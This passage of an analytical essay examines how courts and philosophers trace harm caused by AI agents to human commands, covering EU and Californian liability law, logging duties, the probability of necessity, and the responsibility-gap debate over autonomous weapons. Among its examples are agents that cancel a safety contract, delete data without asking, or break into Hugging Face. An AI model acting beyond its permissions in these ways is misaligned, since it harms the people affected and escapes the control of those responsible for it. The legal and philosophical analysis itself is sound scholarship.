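| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

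Courts are supposed to judge whether damage is "typical" mainly by looking at similar cases, and there are few cases of agents cancelling alarm contracts. Daniel would therefore probably rely on the rule in the last row. One example of excessive difficulty in the recitals, having to explain the inner workings of an AI system, fits his case. Daniel would not have to explain them, but he would still have to show that the defect was a likely cause of his burns.

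The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It might produce a log showing that a manager at the property company approved the cancellation, or an engineer's report that servicing would not have found the fault in the alarm. It also has a separate defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. After the widely reported deletions of 2025 and 2026, a maker of agents would struggle to claim that nobody could have discovered that agents take drastic steps without asking. Makers may still be tempted to try this defence because so little is known about why models act as they do.

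The directive also removes most of the difficulty with intervening causes. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same, so the caretaker's carelessness would not reduce that liability. Daniel's own carelessness could reduce his compensation.

The directive's disclosure rule covers evidence that the defendant has, and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the agent stores its log on the property company's computers, as OpenClaw stores its data on the user's, the agent's maker may have nothing to disclose.

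The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of property or data not used professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that financial loss alone is not covered, and reports that JPMorgan Chase has told customers they will bear such losses if they give an agent their login details. In similar cases under the directive, Nora could claim for her deleted mail, and perhaps for what the lost lease cost her, if the agent was defective. PocketOS could not claim for its business records, nor Heyneman for his trip to Davos. Shambaugh's damaged reputation would not count either.

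### The presumption the EU abandoned

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped Daniel against the property company, which gave the command. It would have let a court presume the link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output if three conditions held:

- the defendant had broken a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- it was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the output;
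- the claimant had proved that the output led to the damage.

Suppose the maker's instructions required a person to approve any change to a safety contract, and the property company switched approval off. If that broke a duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the cancellation. The company could then have tried to show that its managers approved every request without reading it, so the agent would have cancelled the contract anyway. The presumption would have mattered most when reruns were inconclusive. If asking for approval had lowered the cancellation rate in the reruns from 60% to 40%, Daniel might have failed to prove the link under the ordinary standard, but a court could still have found an influence "reasonably likely".

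Under the proposal, the presumption would have covered systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category only if a court first found that proof would be excessively difficult. Private users who simply started a product as intended were exempt, so the presumption would rarely have applied to someone like Nora.

It also excluded cases in which an AI system only advised a person who then acted. The Commission reasoned that causation was no harder to prove in such cases than in cases without AI, because the damage could be traced to a human act. The strike on Minab suggests that this reasoning was too optimistic. People approved that attack, but it is still hard to tell whether Maven's reported recommendation made them check less carefully.

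The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Its stated reason was that no agreement was in sight, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a blog post from an association of private international lawyers. Daniel can therefore use an EU presumption against the agent's maker, but not against the company that gave the command unless that company developed the agent itself.

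### California's ban on one defence

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

If Daniel sued in California, the property company could not escape liability by saying the agent chose to cancel on its own. It could still argue that the alarm would have failed anyway or that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation, because the statute explicitly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. It could also blame the agent's maker for part of the harm.

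The argument that AB 316 bars overlaps with those it permits. The permitted argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do relies on much the same facts as the barred argument that the agent acted autonomously. A court might let the company show that the agent had handled hundreds of contracts sensibly, but reject the conclusion that the agent's independence frees the company from liability. How much AB 316 changes will depend on how judges separate the barred argument from the permitted ones.

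Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called the law "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law is simple, but it presumes nothing in the claimant's favour. If Daniel can't prove that an exception would have saved the contract, the company can win without mentioning autonomy. Shambaugh would have the same problem in a Californian court, because he would still need the operator's name and evidence of what the operator did.

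### Duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Their providers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments called the AI omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

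Even when they apply, the duties may not help Daniel. An agent that manages ordinary contracts is probably not high-risk, although one that controls critical infrastructure might be. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a court case. The Product Liability Directive gives victims three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable. Daniel's fire came seven months after the cancellation, so a company that kept its log for only the minimum period could lawfully have deleted the relevant part before he was hurt.

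The two laws are meant to reinforce each other. The AI Act requires logs but gives victims no right to see them, as the Commission noted in 2022. The Product Liability Directive lets victims demand them from a manufacturer in court. The directive's recitals say that courts should presume a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. The postponement weakens this presumption because the AI Act does not yet require such a function for most AI systems.

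According to Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, cited in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the EU's AI Office has been able since 2 August to demand information about safety practices from developers of general-purpose models, and to fine them. These powers may expose careless developers, but they do not give a victim the log of a particular run.

### Proposals from 2026

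Yao argues that American courts can handle AI agents with doctrines they already apply to people. A court would look for the harmful step in the log and check whether a person had set a goal, whether the agent's stated subgoals or tool requests connected that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and, if the step was risky, whether anyone had confirmed it.

The agent cancelled the alarm contract to save money, so Yao would compare it to an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability would tend to shift to whoever built or supplied an agent that could cancel safety contracts without confirmation. If the agent had instead adopted a goal of its own, Yao would compare it to an employee on a "frolic", who has departed so far from the job that the employer is no longer liable. The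 developer would then be strictly liable for a defective design. If the log was missing or incomplete, a court could draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging, or make that party disprove the claim.

The proposal for missing logs seems sensible, since otherwise a company could protect itself by recording nothing. The contractor comparison is less convincing because it gives users a reason to keep commands vague. People already cheat more readily when they can set a goal instead of writing rules. Yao partly answers this by letting courts assign some fault to users who knowingly grant an agent very broad authority. The second check also relies on the model's stated subgoals, which may not be what drove its actions.

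Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose comparing AI systems to animals instead. They draw on medieval English law to sort the systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranians", such as a city's advice chatbot | "Foxes", such as an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
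| High risk | "Pit bulls", such as a system that ranks emergency patients | "Wolves", such as agents that earn money and create further agents without oversight |

For owned animals, this approach makes the command much less important. Someone bitten by a dog needs to know who owned it, but not what the owner told it to do. That is attractive when, as Weinstock notes, one agent may distribute work to thousands of others. However, the rule still requires identifying an owner, and Shambaugh could not find one.

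The categories can also be hard to apply. Farrar cites OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) in July 2026, as an example of something close to a wolf. But those agents had an obvious owner, so they seem more like pit bulls that got loose.

That incident also revived the European debate. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new AI liability act. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development. Her concern is justified because a manufacturer can avoid liability under the Product Liability Directive by proving that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Developers might use this defence for unreleased models that escape during tests. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right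 member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But that Act mainly aims to prevent harm and, as the Commission recognised in 2022, does not compensate victims.

### Why criminal courts need more than a presumption

In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, including causation when the crime requires a result such as a death. Lowering that standard because AI is hard to explain would risk imprisoning innocent people, and the Commission's withdrawn proposal expressly excluded criminal liability. In Daniel's more favourable example, reruns showed that the exception would have prevented at least 92% of cancellations. That might win him compensation, but it leaves up to an 8% chance that the missing exception made no difference, which is probably a reasonable doubt.

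*Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) examines whether programmers can be criminally responsible when a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon kills someone. The but-for test works well when someone aims a gun and fires, but badly for programmers, because their work is one of many necessary conditions and the death may come years later, after contributions from data suppliers, users and bystanders.

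Criminal law therefore adds tests, many of which depend on foreseeability. Under one theory in the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, the result must fall within the risk that the defendant knew or should have known about. Some German theories require the defendant to have created or increased an unlawful risk of the kind the broken rule was meant to prevent. The chapter combines these ideas and would link a programmer to a harm only if the harm came from a foreseeable risk that it was the programmer's own job to prevent.

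On this view, a badly designed algorithm for recognising pedestrians could link its programmer to a death. The link would break if a pedestrian unforeseeably slipped into the road. If someone makes a car swerve by putting stickers on the road, the link depends on whether the programmer should have foreseen such an attack and guarded against it.

This approach protects programmers from blame for other people's mistakes, but a company could divide the work so finely that nobody's job covered a particular risk. The chapter places the design of a car's warning display outside the programmer's role, and errors in labelling data may be yet another person's responsibility. Each person might then be innocent even though the company had built a dangerous car.

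Prosecutors may also charge the person nearest to the harm. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators faulted both Uber and the safety driver, who was allegedly watching television. Prosecutors charged the driver but dropped the investigation into the company. Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* describes a similar pattern in aviation, where pilots remained the focus of responsibility as automated systems took over more of the flying.

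War crimes are even harder to prove, because a programmer's negligence is not enough, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough under the Rome Statute. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-assisted targeting.

### Whether it is enough to settle who pays

One objection to civil presumptions is that they settle who pays without establishing what caused the harm. If the agent's maker can't rebut the presumption, Daniel receives compensation, but nobody learns whether the cancellation resulted from the agent's design, the missing exception or random token sampling.

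This hardly matters to Daniel, who has medical bills that someone has to pay while the cause is uncertain. Without a presumption, he pays them, and the court knows no more about what happened than it would with one. The maker knows more about the agent, can usually insure itself, and can spread the cost across its customers, so the presumption is fair as a rule for compensation.

Liability is also meant to encourage care, not only to compensate victims. If the maker pays for fires caused by property companies' careless commands, those companies have little reason to write better ones. Yao makes a similar point about insurance, which can settle who pays but may encourage carelessness if it isn't tied to precautions. The maker may try to recover its payment from the property company under national law, and the two would then have to argue about the command after all, though they would be better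 able than Daniel to pay for experts and reruns.

Presumptions can also produce evidence, because a maker that wants to rebut one has a reason to keep logs and test its agents. But this incentive is weak for small claims, where an investigation may cost more than the compensation. Many makers will pay these claims without investigating, so a record of the payments would be poor evidence of how often agents' defects cause harm.

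## Whether full autonomy would make the link impossible to determine

A legal presumption lets a court decide a claim while the cause of the harm is still unknown. Some writers suggest that as AI systems become more autonomous, nobody will be able to find the cause. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that when agents decide independently, "there may be no traceable causal connection" between a decision and any particular human.

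Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem for about twenty years, mostly using an imaginary weapon that chooses its own targets. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft bombs them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be a burden or because the deaths would frighten other soldiers, and not because it malfunctioned or misread its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face that charge when an AI does it.

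### What Matthias and Sparrow argued

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, whose argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they answer for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects.
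3. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. He says the operator is not responsible, because the cause was "a decision taken by the machine's control software" and not a manual command. This is the closest he comes to denying a causal link to a human command, but the example doesn't rule one out. Someone presumably sent the rover to explore, and it would not have reached the hole otherwise.

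Matthias also describes a rover without any autonomy. A technician steers it from Earth, but signals take 20 minutes to arrive and a sandstorm hides the ground, so the technician drives it into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for that loss either, although the technician's commands plainly caused it. So on his account, there can be an obvious causal link even when nobody is responsible.

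Sparrow argues by elimination:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot answer for the bombing if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if it has learned to make choices they could not predict.
3. The officer who sent the weapon cannot fairly answer for it, because the officer did not control its choice of target.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because punishment requires the ability to suffer.
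5. Nobody can answer for the bombing, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow writes that his subject is moral and legal responsibility, "not mere causal responsibility", and accepts that orders influence the weapon's actions without determining them. His story also gives the facts an investigator would want, including the machine's reasons. The responsibility gap he describes would exist even when everyone knows the command was a cause. Neither argument supports the claim that the link would be impossible to determine.

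### Four different claims

That claim could mean at least four things, and only one of them is simply about what investigators can know.

| Claim | What kind of claim it is | What it would mean for the surrendering soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence would be missing | About knowledge | Nobody could recover the weapon's orders or what its cameras recorded |
| The command would make no difference | About fact | The weapon would have bombed them whatever its orders |
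| The machine's choice would break the link | About which causes should count | The order contributed, but the weapon's decision cancels its importance |
| There would be no command to trace | About fact | Nobody told the weapon to do anything |

### Missing evidence

A weapon that chooses its own targets could also store every order and image it used, whereas a human pilot's reasons leave no such record. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons, cites the legal scholar Dan Saxon's argument that the recording systems on autonomous drones might even make it easier to establish individual criminal responsibility.

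Weapons that work without communication links make evidence easier to lose. Sparrow points out that armies will want such weapons because the links are an obvious target. Without a link, a weapon may hold the only records of its attack and, like the Kargu-2, may destroy them when it explodes. Designers could add a recorder that survives the explosion, though an army that expects difficult questions about its attacks may not want one.

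Learning creates another difficulty. Matthias notes that engineers cannot read what a neural network has learned and can only test how it behaves. If the network continues to learn, the weapon they test in June may not behave like the one that flew in May. To preserve the evidence, the operator would have to save a copy of the weapon's software, orders and memories before each flight. This requires storage and discipline, but no scientific breakthrough. Evidence about an autonomous weapon may often be missing, but autonomy does not make that unavoidable.

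### Whether the command made a difference

Today's agents respond to what people tell them. In Anthropic's reruns, for example, a note from the operator forbidding access kept Claude Opus 4.7 away from a real company's site every time. Even if a future weapon harmed surrendering soldiers about equally often under two different orders, the choice of order could still have made a difference.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, show why this conclusion would be too quick. They define the "probability of necessity" as the probability that a result would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both did happen. Let *p* be the rate of harm under the order that the officer gave, and *q* the rate under an alternative order. Assume that the choice of order is independent of everything else that affects the harm, as it is when researchers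 assign orders at random in reruns. The probability of necessity, PN, then has these limits:

- PN is at least (*p* − *q*)/*p*, or 0 if that is negative.
- PN is at most (1 − *q*)/*p*, or 1 if that is larger.

Suppose that the order "engage legitimate targets" leads to harm in 4% of missions, and "engage only moving vehicles" in 1%. In 1,000 missions, at most 10 of the 40 that were harmful under the first order would also have been harmful under the second. The probability that a harmful mission would have avoided harm under the second order is therefore at least (0.04 − 0.01)/0.04, or 0.75. It could be as high as 1 if the second order would have led to harm only in other missions.

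If both orders lead to harm in 4% of runs, the limits are 0 and 1. The same 40 missions in every 1,000 might go wrong under either order, in which case the choice of order never matters. Or each order might lead to harm in a different 40, for instance if one endangers soldiers on foot and the other endangers soldiers beside their trucks. The choice would then decide the outcome in all of those missions. As with "clear" and "tidy" in Nora's case, more reruns would not reveal how far the two groups of missions overlap.

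Tian and Pearl prove that their limits are "sharp", meaning nobody can tighten them without further assumptions or another kind of data. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) explains that sharp limits allow only combinations that some causal model could produce.

| Harm under the order given | Harm under the alternative | Probability that the harm needed the order |
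|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | Between 0.75 and 1 |
| 4% | 4% | Between 0 and 1 |
| 90% | 90% | Between 0 and 0.11 |
| 4% | 0% | Exactly 1 |

The third row shows that equal rates can still be informative. If 900 of 1,000 missions would end in harm under the alternative, at most 100 would end well under it, so the officer's order made the difference in at most 100 of the 900 harmful missions. The uncertainty is greatest when harm is rare, as harm of this kind should be with any weapon that a law-abiding army is willing to use.

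The last row compares the order with leaving the weapon in its hangar. A weapon that never takes off can't bomb anyone, so the harm certainly depended on the order to fly, however freely the weapon chooses its targets. This conclusion fails only if something else might have killed the soldiers anyway, such as a second aircraft over the same valley. Investigators would then need a method like Halpern's, which holds some facts fixed, as with the midnight rule and Nora's inbox.

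Tian and Pearl also define a "probability of sufficiency", which is the probability that a supposed cause would have produced the result in a case where neither occurred. For the order to fly, this is only 4%. The harm therefore certainly required the order, but the order was very unlikely to produce it. Much of the disagreement about autonomous weapons seems to come from confusing these two probabilities. When Matthias and Sparrow say that the officer lacks control, they mostly mean that the order does little to determine the outcome, whereas the but-for test depends only on whether the harm would have happened without the order.

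### What could narrow the range

One way to get an exact answer is to assume that the first order never prevents harm that the alternative would have caused. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity. The probability of necessity then equals its lower limit, which is 0.75 when the rates are 4% and 1%, and 0 when both are 4%. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to outcomes with several ordered levels, such as no injury, injury and death, and finds that monotonicity narrows the limits there too. But the assumption is doubtful for two differently worded orders, because each might send the weapon to a different place and so spare people the other would have endangered.

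Investigators could instead replay the mission with the other order while holding the random draws fixed, as Chatzi and colleagues do with language models. They would also have to hold the weather and sensor readings fixed. The original mission would then have a single outcome under each order, and the 4% rates would no longer matter.

The soldiers might have behaved differently if the weapon had approached from another direction, and no recording shows what they would have done. Tian and Pearl also point out that using these probabilities in later decisions requires assuming that hidden background conditions stay constant. They consider this assumption reasonable for machines and patients, less reasonable for economies, where people constantly react to one another and to outside shocks, and wrong for quantum systems, where chance is intrinsic. A battlefield is probably more like an economy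 than a machine.

Field records can sometimes answer questions that reruns cannot, because officers do not choose orders at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permissive order and a cautious order each lead to harm in 40 of 1,000 randomised tests. In the field, officers give each order in 1,000 missions, and harm occurs in 80 of the cautious missions and 20 of the permissive ones. If the tests represent field conditions, giving the cautious order in all 2,000 missions would have led to harm in about 80. The 1,000 missions that used it already account for that many, so none of the 20 harmful missions under the permissive order would have ended in harm under the cautious one.

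Tian and Pearl give a medical example with the same structure. Randomised trial data alone would suggest a 12.5% probability that a drug was necessary for a patient's death, but adding records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug raises it to 100%. They acknowledge that they made up the numbers, and real records will seldom be so neat. But the example shows that investigators may still learn something when further reruns cannot help.

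### Whether the machine's choice would break the link

When Sparrow writes that a system's autonomy breaks the connection between its programmers and its results, he means the connection that would make the programmers responsible. The causal connection remains, since the weapon in his example could not have chosen to bomb the soldiers if nobody had built it or sent it out. More evidence about the bombing will not settle whether the weapon's choice should count as an intervening cause, because that depends on which causes deserve attention.

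He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but who cannot bear full responsibility for what they do. The comparison seems to count against the idea that autonomy breaks the link between a command and its results. An adult who arms children and sends them into a village is clearly a cause of the killings that follow. Most people would also hold that adult responsible, especially because the children have a limited understanding of what they are doing.

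Oimann accepts that delegation makes the causal connection between an order and its execution less direct, but points out that human subordinates in ordinary armies also have discretion, and responsibility still passes up the chain of command.

Under the definition of control in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019), an officer controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, some order would bring it about and it would not occur without that order. An officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound therefore controls whether the compound is bombed. If the officer instead tells the weapon to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, it might choose another target or none in similar situations, so the officer does not control whether it bombs any particular one.

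The patrol order meets only the second half of this definition, because the weapon would not have bombed that target without the order. The but-for test requires only that half, so an officer can cause a bombing without controlling it.

Himmelreich argues that the officer does control something more general, namely whether the weapon is deployed and may bomb some target or none. He compares this with a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer controls whether one of them dies, though not which one, and is obviously responsible. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because the killer ensures that someone dies, whereas the officer's weapon may bomb nothing. Once the weapon is flying, "some target or none" covers everything that could happen, so controlling that outcome is little more than controlling whether the weapon flies.

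His argument becomes stronger when someone orders many missions. If each has a 4% chance of harming surrendering soldiers, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such case in 100 missions is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. A general who orders the whole campaign therefore comes close to controlling whether such a bombing happens, although neither the general nor any officer controls which mission it happens on. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. He is right that they don't, but the general can still use them to estimate roughly how many errors to expect.

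According to Himmelreich, the officer on a single mission must answer for taking the risk. In his example, a climber and a ranger die during a mountain rescue. The rescue commander wanted both to survive and may deserve no blame, but still has to explain the decision to send the rangers. Himmelreich admits that this view does not account for the intuition that the officer is responsible for the particular bombing. Others preserve that intuition by weakening the definition of control or by denying that responsibility requires control.

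Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. He writes that if autonomy only meant unpredictability, using the weapon would be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He thinks an autonomous weapon also really chooses, but says the nature of this freedom must remain "somewhat mysterious" in his paper. His conclusion about the officer depends on this freedom. A weapon that acts for reasons may even be easier to anticipate than a stray shell, since the officer can consider in advance what its goals would lead it to do.

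### Whether there would be no command to trace

At the highest level of autonomy, the weapon chooses its goals as well as its targets, so human orders need not mention prisoners or even enemy soldiers. But in a footnote, Sparrow suggests that people might program such a weapon to preserve friendly forces, attack enemy morale or gather data on new munitions, and that these objectives could lead it to bomb the soldiers. If so, the command to trace is the standing goal that someone wrote before the mission, and investigators could change that goal and rerun the weapon.

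Even without such a goal, someone switched the weapon on, and that act passes the but-for test. But so do many remote events, such as the officer's birth. A detailed order to bomb a column of soldiers helps explain why the weapon attacked that column, while switching the weapon on explains only why it was active. To explain the rest, investigators would have to examine its training and surroundings and allow for chance. Full autonomy therefore leaves a link to a human act but can make that link much less informative.

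With present-day agents, the problem is more often too many commands than too few. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists many sources that can shape what an agent does, including sensors and other agents, and concludes that it is hard to blame any one individual because nobody has complete control. This is a reasonable worry about responsibility, but an investigator could vary each source in a rerun to see whether the agent acts differently.

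*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a harder case, an AI that has no identifiable owner and might continue to function for a long time without human oversight. For example, a trading agent might pay its own server bills for ten years after its owner dies, and then cause a crash. If nobody knows who launched it, the difficulty is missing evidence. If people do know, the crash can be traced to a human act, but there is no living person to hold responsible. The same would be true if a successor designed by the agent caused the crash, though the chain would be one step longer. There would be no human act to trace only if no person had any part in the system's origin, which is not true of any AI system so far.

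### Tracing to a person and tracing to a command

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aims to prevent responsibility gaps through design. It sets two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. A weapon that meets it would hold its fire in many different settings when soldiers surrender. The philosophers illustrate failure with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. A weapon might similarly spare surrendering soldiers in every test because they all carried white flags, then bomb some who had only raised their hands. Testers could look for this flaw by changing one detail at a time.

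The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, in which a driver who was incapable at the moment of the crash is responsible because they chose to drink earlier.

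The tracing condition concerns whether someone understood enough to answer for a result, such as a bombing. Tracing the bombing to a command is a separate, causal question of whether it depended on an order, and a bombing can meet either test without meeting the other.

Suppose a complete log proves that an officer's order led to the bombing. Because of poor training, the officer believed that the weapon always recognised surrender. The programmers knew that it didn't, but assumed that officers would allow for this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a case like this has a responsibility gap, despite the proven link to the command, because nobody both understood the weapon's limits and accepted responsibility for its use. Now suppose instead that the log is lost, but the chief engineer knew that the weapon sometimes bombed surrendering soldiers, approved it anyway and expected to answer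 for the results. The weapon then meets the tracing condition, although nobody can tell which order led to the bombing.

Even on their own terms, the case of the poorly trained officer may not leave a gap. Their definition requires only that someone be in a position to understand, and the programmers could presumably have found out that others would blame them. The comparison with drunk driving also suggests looking further back, to whoever sent out the officer without proper training.

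Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system safe or good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon can be under meaningful human control while it carries out an unlawful attack exactly as its commander wishes. They also leave open whose reasons the system should track and which of those reasons are relevant, so two people could agree on the definition but disagree about whether a particular weapon satisfies it.

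### What is left of the responsibility gap

Many who reply to Matthias and Sparrow look for someone else to hold responsible. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that nobody is to blame, because people can be responsible indirectly. They think the real danger is a shortfall in control.

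Oimann objects that some replies of this kind address a different question. Those who believe in the gap are usually concerned only with whether a weapon's users are responsible for a particular outcome after it has happened. Showing that an engineer was responsible for a poor design doesn't show that anyone was responsible for the weapon's use. Oimann also argues that better tracing technology couldn't close the gap, because it would identify causes without settling who deserves blame. This seems right, and it means that a responsibility gap is not evidence that the causes are untraceable.

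Others accept that sometimes nobody is responsible but deny that this is unique to autonomous weapons. Oimann describes an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller about a bridge that engineers design to a reasonable standard of safety. If a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller would treat deaths from an autonomous weapon the same way if everyone had taken the necessary precautions. Patrick Taylor Smith adds that human soldiers also cause deaths for which nobody answers.

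The comparison with the bridge is persuasive for rare and surprising failures. It is less persuasive for a weapon that harms surrendering soldiers in 4% of missions, because whoever sets the safety standard has decided to accept those deaths. That decision is a human act, and the person who made it can be asked to justify it.

The debate continues, partly over what a responsibility gap is. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that it reduces either to the familiar problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm, or to the responsibility of a group as a whole. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) defends the view that a gap is always a problem against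 Peter Königs, who accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but doubts that the gaps need to trouble anyone.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a more practical remedy, "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would meet Sparrow's demand that someone be responsible, and the person's consent would make it less unfair to punish them for a choice the machine made. Like a legal presumption, it would assign responsibility even if nobody ever found out why the weapon bombed the soldiers. But the agreement would do nothing to prevent another bombing if the volunteer had no power to ground the weapon or change its orders.
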